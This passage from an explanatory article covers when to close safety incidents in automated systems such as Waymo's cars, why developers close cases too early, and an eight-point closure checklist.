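A wider fix can block harmless uses and cause new faults. Waymo's impeding error appeared after a release meant to change how its cars predict other road users. For a minor failure, leaving working software alone can be safer.

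A low failure rate doesn't by itself show that a fix is enough. Cars rarely pass a stopped school bus, but one pass can kill a child. An average of past incidents is a poor guide to the risk when the worst outcome hasn't happened yet.

### Why developers stop too early

The pressure to act is greatest while a failure is in the news, and a narrow patch is often enough to end the coverage. After that, work on the mechanism behind the failure competes with new features for time and money. Much of the remaining harm falls on people other than the developers, such as the owner of a dented car or a patient who misreads a blood test.

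Investigating further can also create problems for the company. If an engineer at a carmaker looks for variants of a fault, the search may set off another recall, whereas stopping after the first cause leaves the company with less to report. Lawyers may also worry that a thorough internal list of failure mechanisms will be used as evidence in court.

Companies also face pressure not to close a case too early. Regulators can demand records, and repeated failures can bring much heavier penalties than the first, as when California banned Waymo from freeways. But these penalties are uncertain and come later, while the savings from closing a case are immediate.

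A developer can counter the temptation to stop early by setting the threshold for closure before the release, giving the decision to someone who did not work on the fix, and recording the reason for closure. In both the braking and Summon cases, NHTSA stated that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act again.

### A closure checklist

Before closing an incident, the person responsible should be able to confirm the following:

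1. The team defined the failure class by its harm and has not narrowed the definition since.
2. Every known mechanism has a fix, or a written reason for leaving it alone.
3. The new version passes on held-out variants that the old version failed, and it still handles similar harmless cases.
4. The failure rate in real use has stayed below a limit set before release, over enough exposure to detect a problem.
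5. Someone has removed each containment measure or accepted it as permanent, knowing what it blocks.
6. The record states whether the case is closing because the fix worked or because the harm is small.
7. The trigger and its variants stay in the tests for every future release.
8. A named person keeps watching the rate and knows what result would reopen the case.
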